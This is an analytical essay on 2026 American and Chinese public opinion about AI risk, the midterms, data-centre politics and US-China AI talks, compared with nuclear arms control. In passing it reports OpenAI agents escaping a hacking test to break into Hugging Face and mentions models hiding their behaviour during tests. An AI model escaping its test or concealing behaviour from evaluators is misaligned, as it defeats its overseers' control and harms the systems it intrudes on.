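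Many people fear harms from AI that are less dramatic than extinction. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 American adults about their fears in April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. About 52% were afraid or very afraid that AI would damage politics. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. The fear that AI would damage the economy ranked seventh, at about 50%.

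### What raised concern in 2026

Three kinds of news could have alarmed people that summer and autumn. The most striking event was a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and at first neither company knew. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

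In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he thought AI might be on a path to wiping out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower development, and two other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, agreed with him. Political scientists call such statements elite cues because people who can't judge a technical question themselves often rely on prominent figures who seem able to.

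Earlier polls suggest that this news didn't create the alarm. In the 2023 poll that the Center for AI Safety cited, 61% already believed AI threatened humanity's future. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told the Economist and YouGov in May 2026, two months before the intrusion, that AI was moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% called the pace too fast in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Because different pollsters get different results, the lower figure doesn't prove that concern fell, but a large rise seems unlikely.

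Answers also changed little in polls that repeated a question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be due to chance.

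The public was therefore already uneasy before the events and warnings of 2026, though these could still have made the danger more prominent or more specific. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Nobody seems to have measured the effect by asking the same question about human survival before and after the summer.

Party leaders seem to have had limited influence on whether people believe in the danger. President Trump has dismissed it, yet 60% of those who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The two groups differ more on what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favouring a pause. Trump's opposition may explain part of that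 gap, but Republicans were warier of regulation long before AI.

AI company leaders are unusual messengers because the public doesn't trust them, with 74% in Quinnipiac's poll reporting little or no trust. Even so, about half of those in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. A warning against one's own product can persuade even people who distrust the speaker. It can also strengthen the case for outside regulation, since a person may think Amodei is sincere and still not want him to supervise himself.

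### Safety or staying ahead

Several September polls asked people to weigh caution against progress. Quinnipiac's question, reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), produced the largest majority.

| Poll | Choice | For caution | For progress | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Safety, or staying at the forefront of AI innovation | 81% | 14% | International Business Times |
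| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | The Straits Times |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing development be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue because of the benefits | 48% | 31% | The Express Tribune |

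Support for caution ranges from 48% to 81%, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Hardly anyone is against safety, and a question that sets it against "innovation" doesn't specify what a safer policy would involve or what people would lose. Politico asked about a specific step, a pause, and included an argument against it. Fewer than half of its respondents favored caution, and 22% said they didn't know.

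Mentioning other countries may also affect how people answer. The share that preferred progress was nine points higher in a poll that described it as staying ahead of the world than in one that described it as staying at the forefront of innovation, although the two polls differed in other ways. A CBS News poll that named China found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted AI development to slow down.

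Those two answers conflict only if China keeps developing AI at its present speed. If both countries slowed down, the United States could still stay ahead. None of the questions in the table specifies what China would do. That detail changed poll results in the 1950s, when most Americans opposed a unilateral halt to nuclear tests but supported a ban that also bound the Soviet Union. A pollster who asked about a limit that applied to both countries, with inspections, would learn more about the prospects for an agreement.

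Competition with China ranks lower when people rate each goal separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly.

### The midterm elections

Belief in the danger did not make AI a leading election issue. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff listed AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living.

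By October AI looked more important to voters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the 1,119 adults in an AP-NORC survey, taken from 8 to 12 October, named AI among the most important issues in their vote. But respondents could name as many issues as they liked, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living and 64% the war with Iran. A third of the public can name an issue as important even if almost nobody ranks it first, so the two surveys don't show how much AI's importance to voters rose over the summer.

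Voters did act on one part of AI, the data centre. A Quinnipiac poll found that 72% opposed building one in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor who worked on the poll, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it takes up a physical location. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, compared AI companies to earlier businesses that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up". Voters there were worried about electricity bills and jobs.

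Exit polls support her. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though the economy mattered most, followed by the state of democracy. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns. Most people who opposed a data centre near them voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republicans.

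Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, so some may have been using local planning disputes to express a wider distrust of the technology. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are angry about their electricity bills come to dislike AI in general.

A person can hold several of these views at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to kill everyone, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Researchers who study fear appeals would expect someone who feels this powerless to put the larger danger out of his mind.

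### What Washington did

Politicians from both ends of the spectrum took up the issue in September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September whose main speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for a halt until there were mandatory safeguards and tests. The House of Representatives was in recess until after the election, so no bill could pass before then.

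Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Public pressure may have influenced the accord's timing. Trump had mocked warnings about AI, polls showed large majorities for safeguards, and the midterms were five weeks away. But the companies had already offered much of what they agreed to. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever its competitors did. Altman soon made the same promise. The accord also gave both sides an answer to critics who demanded a binding law. Nobody outside the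 White House has seen internal records that would show which motive mattered most.

Other policies began too early for the alarm of autumn 2026 to have caused them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, to take effect in January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

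General unease about AI may have contributed to these earlier steps. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Few senators wanted to defend the ban in public. But their reasons for removing it included protecting children, musicians and the powers of state governments, and fear of extinction was a small part of the debate. Trump responded in December with an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

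Van Hollen blames money for the gap between public opinion and law. He argues that technology investors helped return Trump to the White House in exchange for "a free hand on AI policy". Van Hollen belongs to the opposing party and offers no proof of a deal, but the industry has spent heavily on lobbying and campaigns. A small group that cares intensely about a policy can often defeat a large majority that cares a little, which is the situation found in the polls on salience.

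Trump also had little to lose by keeping his AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but in another AP-NORC survey that autumn, 64% disapproved of his performance as president. Most of those who disliked his AI policy probably disliked him already, so a stricter policy would have won him few new supporters.

Data centres are the clearest case of the public influencing politicians, because candidates changed what they campaigned on and some of them won. Limits on building data centres could slow AI development, since training the largest models takes enormous computing power. But a company may build in another state or country instead.

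### Whether alarm slows a race or speeds it up

Some people who take the danger seriously worry that warning about it makes things worse. A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies both that the technology will be extremely powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. A government that believes the first claim but doubts the second has a new reason to race to build AI.

The payoff example used earlier shows how this could happen. A government that expects its rival to hold back will do the same if racing alone carries at least a 1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose a warning leads the government to raise its estimate of that risk from 0.5% to 2%, but also to value winning at 6 instead of 4. Without a catastrophe, racing alone would then beat mutual restraint by 3 instead of 1, so the risk would have to reach 3% to deter the government. It therefore still races, even though its estimate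 of the risk has quadrupled.

In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The letter helped start the research that became the Manhattan Project. OpenAI has partly similar origins. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

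In both cases, though, the warning went privately to people who could build the technology, and it came with the news that a rival might build it. Public alarm is different because it can cause leaders to lose political support for racing. A warning's effect also depends on what its audience already knows. Roosevelt had probably never considered an atomic bomb before he received Einstein's letter. By 2026 nobody in Washington needed a prediction of extinction to see that AI was valuable, and Trump was committed to winning the race before the September warnings. Those warnings probably raised people's estimates of AI's risk more than their estimates of its value.

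The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. To a campaigner, it showed that a leading company could lose control of its own agents. But an intelligence agency could take it as a demonstration that hundreds of AI agents can break into a computer system together, a capability the agency might want.

Public alarm seems most likely to help when people fear the technology itself and can support a limit that also binds the rival. It seems most likely to speed up a race when people fear what the rival will do with AI. Americans hold both fears, and the second can easily grow if politicians encourage it. No study has yet measured how AI warnings affect a government's decision to race, so both claims about alarm rest mostly on analogy and a few cases.

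### Opinion and regulation in China

Chinese people appear much more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question measures attitudes to everyday products, and a person can like a translation app while fearing a far more capable system.

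An earlier survey, conducted in 2023 by a group led by the Chinese AI ethicist Yi Zeng, asked about something closer to that fear. It questioned more than 500 people in China about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 27% supported the pause, while around nine in ten wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to apply to large models. The respondents were not a random sample, but the results resemble the American pattern, in which many more people favour safety measures than favour a halt.

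Both surveys have serious limitations. Ipsos notes that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the country. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. When Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues asked Chinese citizens directly about the Communist Party, more than 90% expressed support. With a method that hid individual answers, the figure fell to between 50% and 70%. AI is a less sensitive subject, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody knows its size.

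Russians, who also live under an authoritarian government, were willing to express concern. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey in which 1,800 adults were asked from 3 to 6 November whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. 18% said definitely, 41% said probably, and 31% thought the fears were exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the United States the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

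China has regulated AI more than the United States has nationally, though it has had no comparable public campaign. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated material. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling some of their customised agents as the date approached.

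Most of these rules protect users, social order and the Communist Party's control of information. The 2023 rules exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public, so they don't stop a company from training a more powerful model in its own laboratory. But Chinese officials have begun to write about the larger danger of humans losing control of AI, which Chinese standards bodies listed as a risk in a voluntary framework published in September 2025.

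## What shared concern about AI has produced between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first endorsed a common warning about AI in November 2023, at a British government summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, they and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories promised to keep talking but accepted no limits on the AI they could build.

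### Talks that lapsed

Later that month Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks of their own, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this happened because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans saw them as a matter of national security.

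In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new round of talks. It required little concession from either side, because the United States had already adopted the same policy for itself in 2022 and neither country was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. Neither can check that the other complies, because states closely guard the software in their nuclear command systems.

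The Geneva talks ended when Donald Trump returned to office. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had advised the incoming team to continue the talks but found little interest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

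Scholars kept meeting in the meantime. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a session at which experts from both countries compared their definitions of "loss of control" and worked through scenarios about non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently. Senator Bernie Sanders has also convened a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. These meetings don't bind either government, but they could matter later, as the Pugwash conferences did when they helped bring the theory of missile defence to Moscow.

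### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced a model, Mythos, and limited access to it because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that alarm about Mythos in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.

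Officials met the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November" and the Chinese government promised "in November".

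The two statements also use different names for the technology. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese statement uses the ordinary term. So when Trump says he and Xi discussed SI, he doesn't necessarily mean superintelligence as researchers use the word.

Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). In September the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

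Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the round of talks promised for that month. The Chinese foreign ministry's account records both leaders calling for cooperation but describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

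Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" to reporters in Washington. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi's published remarks are more general, saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, 2026).

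VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent then described a further understanding about military AI, which appears in no written statement from the summit. He said in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a narrower restriction. The first version could rule out ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which navies have used for decades, but the second probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

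| Step | What it obliges the two governments to do |
| --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Keep discussing risks with other countries |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing after the meeting itself |
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, without checks |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Hold talks |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Meet again and set up an incident channel, with no stated duty to report any particular incident |
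| "Guardrails", Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing until the governments define them |
| Military understanding, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keep a human involved in major operations, on Bessent's account |

None of these promises is legally binding, and none would require a company to change or delay a model. The dated commitments that followed the Shenzhen meeting were American. On 3 December the White House said that the companies in its voluntary accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

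### Chip restrictions and the argument about a race

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The United States already limited which chips China could buy, and the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* explains. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States had also just signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling.

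The restrictions are strong evidence that shared concern has not replaced rivalry, but weaker evidence that the rivals can't cooperate, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while trying to keep technology from each other. Beijing also went ahead with the summit, whereas in 2022 it suspended climate talks over a visit to Taiwan. Either it now values talking about AI more, or it wanted the trade truce and the spectacle of a summit too much to cancel.

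The chip restrictions slow AI development in China but not in the United States. Some people may still see them as a safety measure, because they slow one of the two leading developers. In the payoff example used earlier, the restrictions could keep a second racer out while leaving the danger that the first creates by itself.

At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The remarks are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but would accept a bargain between two presidents. His condition about value is more restrictive, because limits on the most capable systems would be expensive for the companies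 that build them.

American officials usually describe the competition as a race. Bessent told CNBC that the United States is ahead in an "SI race" and must stay ahead. Some analysts doubt that China has the same goal. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy, with new AI devices and agents reaching more than 70% penetration by 2027. It sets no goal of building superintelligence. But the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may therefore have different goals, and the same may be true in the United States.

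If China mainly wants to spread AI through factories and hospitals, limits on the most powerful systems would interfere little with its plans, and the United States could slow down with less fear of losing its lead. China's main aim is hard to infer from its behaviour, because American restrictions are designed to keep it short of advanced chips, and a country short of chips will build fewer of the largest models whether or not it wants them. China could also decide to compete at the frontier later, if the United States stopped and the chips became available.

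### Why the two governments started talking

Officials in both countries have mentioned losing control of AI. Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control, and Bessent speaks of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". If loss of control were their main fear, we would expect their talks to cover how capable the systems should become, or whether companies should let AI build its own successors. Nothing published about the talks mentions either subject.

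The incident channel fits a narrower fear of accidents and criminals. Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *China US launch AI dialogue* discusses a Tsinghua scholar's warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a badly designed test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have hours to decide whether Washington had ordered it. A message from Washington could help only if those officials believed it.

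Trade also played a part. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who discussed the incident channel, also lead their countries' trade talks. The September summit produced lower tariffs and a Chinese promise to buy American coal as well as the AI dialogue. Beijing may value talks on AI simply because they keep Washington engaged. But trade bargaining doesn't explain the timing. Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan in October 2025 without starting an AI dialogue, and agreed to one only after Mythos had alarmed both governments.

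Xi and Trump have been unusually warm toward each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Meetings are easier to arrange between leaders who get along, but agreements that depend on those leaders may not last, just as the Geneva talks did not survive a change of US president.

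Evidence of public pressure is harder to find. Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November, after his party had lost heavily in the midterms and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Either the losses or the outages could have changed his mind. But voters had been most visibly angry about data centres, and Trump promoted building more of them at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

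Fear of accidents and misuse best explains what the governments have agreed on and why they began in May 2026. The trade truce and the leaders' friendship help explain how they could meet three times in seven months. This gives some support to the claim that a common danger can lead rivals to talk, though the danger in this case seems to have been much smaller than extinction.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

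People often call the incident channel an AI version of the 1963 hotline. The comparison is fairly good, since both are for communicating in an emergency and neither limits weapons. The later arms treaties are a weaker comparison.

AI is far more useful in peacetime than nuclear technology. Nuclear power stations and bombs both need fissile material, which troubled the negotiators of 1946, but most civilian industries don't need nuclear technology. The skills that make an AI model good at writing software also help it find security flaws. Limiting such models would therefore also make them less useful to hospitals, banks and schools, and there is no available substitute, as there was for the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

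During the Cold War, governments owned the bombs, and a president could stop a test by ordering officials to cancel it. Private companies own the leading American AI models, and their accord with Washington is voluntary, so Washington could not reliably promise Beijing that they would stop. Even an agreement to notify each other of serious incidents would be difficult. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. California already requires some reports, but a state law is a weak basis for a promise to a foreign government. On the other hand, employees of leading American AI companies have called for a slower pace, according to ThePrint, whereas missile manufacturers seldom asked for arms control.

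Nobody disputes that a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, but experts still disagree about whether an AI system could escape control and cause a catastrophe, despite some alarming incidents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. He expects deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The lack of such a catastrophe so far may matter less than this suggests, though, since the bombing of Hiroshima did not persuade Stalin to hold back from building nuclear weapons.

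Verification looks like the largest difference between AI and nuclear arms control. Satellites could count missile silos, which was enough for the treaties of 1972. They can detect large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A company can also rent those chips from another continent. The finished model is a file that someone can copy, and many Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download. No later agreement could reverse that.

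Limits on AI would also go out of date faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries capped the computing power used to train any model, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, companies could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have needed eight times the permitted computing when the cap was set. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, whereas a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads means much the same ten years later.

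Some features of AI help inspectors. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could in principle track each chip from the factory, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Inspectors might also check a data centre's records to see how its chips had been used. Researchers have proposed several such methods, but no two rivals have tested them on each other's data centres. Until they do, the nuclear record is a better precedent for AI hotlines and warnings than for a treaty limiting AI.

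### What rivals could share safely

Cooperation on safety could help a rival build a stronger system or reveal how far a state's own work has progressed. The Cold War offers an example of how to manage these risks. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar safeguards, and could encourage this by describing the idea without sharing the design.

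In a 2025 paper on cooperation between geopolitical rivals, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked whether each kind of joint AI research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for such research. The table uses similar questions to assess some of the main options for cooperation.

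| Area | What both could gain | What it might give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common terms and levels of risk | Fewer misunderstandings in a crisis | Very little |
| Reports of accidents | Time to prevent a repeat, and less suspicion of an attack | Weaknesses that someone could exploit |
| Methods for testing models | Better warning of dangerous abilities | Little if they exclude results and hazardous questions |
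| Ways to verify limits | Confidence that the other side complies | Some knowledge of how data centres work |
| Methods for making models obey | Less chance that either loses control | Techniques that also make models more useful |
| Protection against theft of models | Fewer dangerous models in criminal hands | Defences that each side's spies want to defeat |

Joint testing can be safe or dangerous depending on what the laboratories share. Two laboratories could agree on how to measure whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon without exchanging the test questions, which might themselves help someone make one. They might also keep the scores secret, because the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues suggest that knowing exactly how far a rival has got can make both sides less careful in a close race.

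Research on making models obey is a harder case. One technique developed to make language models follow people's intentions also made them pleasant and useful enough to become popular products. Sharing such work could make both countries safer but also speed up the race. Findings about how models fail, such as evidence that they can hide what they are doing during a test, would be easier to share than a complete training method.

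Verification is unusual because rivals have a reason to develop it together. Neither would trust a monitoring device the other had built alone. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle a dispute over how accurate their instruments were. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to detect a forbidden training run in a test data centre with no secrets in it, well before any treaty required it.

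The exchanges Bessent described fit the safer part of this list, as do the Tsinghua scholar's proposals. The scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on testing, common terms and parallel exercises. For such exchanges to work, Beijing would have to send technical experts, as Washington did in Geneva.

### Whether the talks can go further

The best argument that cooperation will widen starts with how quickly it has progressed. In early 2026 the Trump administration had no official dialogue with China on AI. By November the two governments had one, along with a planned channel and an oral understanding about military AI, and Trump had gone from rejecting guardrails to announcing them. The danger that prompted these steps is likely to grow as more capable agents spread. Each incident that both governments see would make it easier for each to believe that the other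 is worried too. In a stag hunt, states need that belief before they will hold back.

Small steps can also make larger ones possible. If American auditors learn to spot models that get into systems unexpectedly, the US government will have more to report and the Chinese government more reason to respond. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expects no major breakthrough soon but told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. American politics may also become more favourable to cooperation, since Democrats won control of Congress in November and some of them, such as Representative Yassamin Ansari, want to pause advanced AI development.

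Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit would require the United States to give up its lead or China to accept being behind. The other analysts VOA interviewed mostly expect a system for reporting incidents and an exchange of views about risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls the conversation about risks "low-hanging fruit".

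Bessent's remarks support McGuire. He blamed AI-based attacks on "dangerous" Chinese models and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Criminals who use AI could endanger both countries, but he described the danger as coming from China and treated it as a reason to keep racing. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military use of AI and drones.

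For the next year or so, McGuire's view is better supported. The two governments have so far made only promises that require them to give up almost nothing, and the channel was not working nearly two months after they announced it. But his argument depends on both sides wanting to lead in AI more than they fear it, and a serious accident could change that. An accident could also make things worse if one country blamed the other. A written limit that either side's companies disliked, unlike another statement about human control, would be good evidence that he is wrong.

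Trade could upset the talks before then. Sky News Arabia reports that in early December the United States warned its companies about new Chinese regulations, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the AI dialogue continues after a quarrel over tariffs, that would suggest both governments want it for its own sake.

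The incident channel will be hardest to use when it is most needed, because a government would have to admit something embarrassing to its rival. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government kept quiet until the radiation had reached Sweden, and other countries may have no similar way to detect an AI accident until it has spread.
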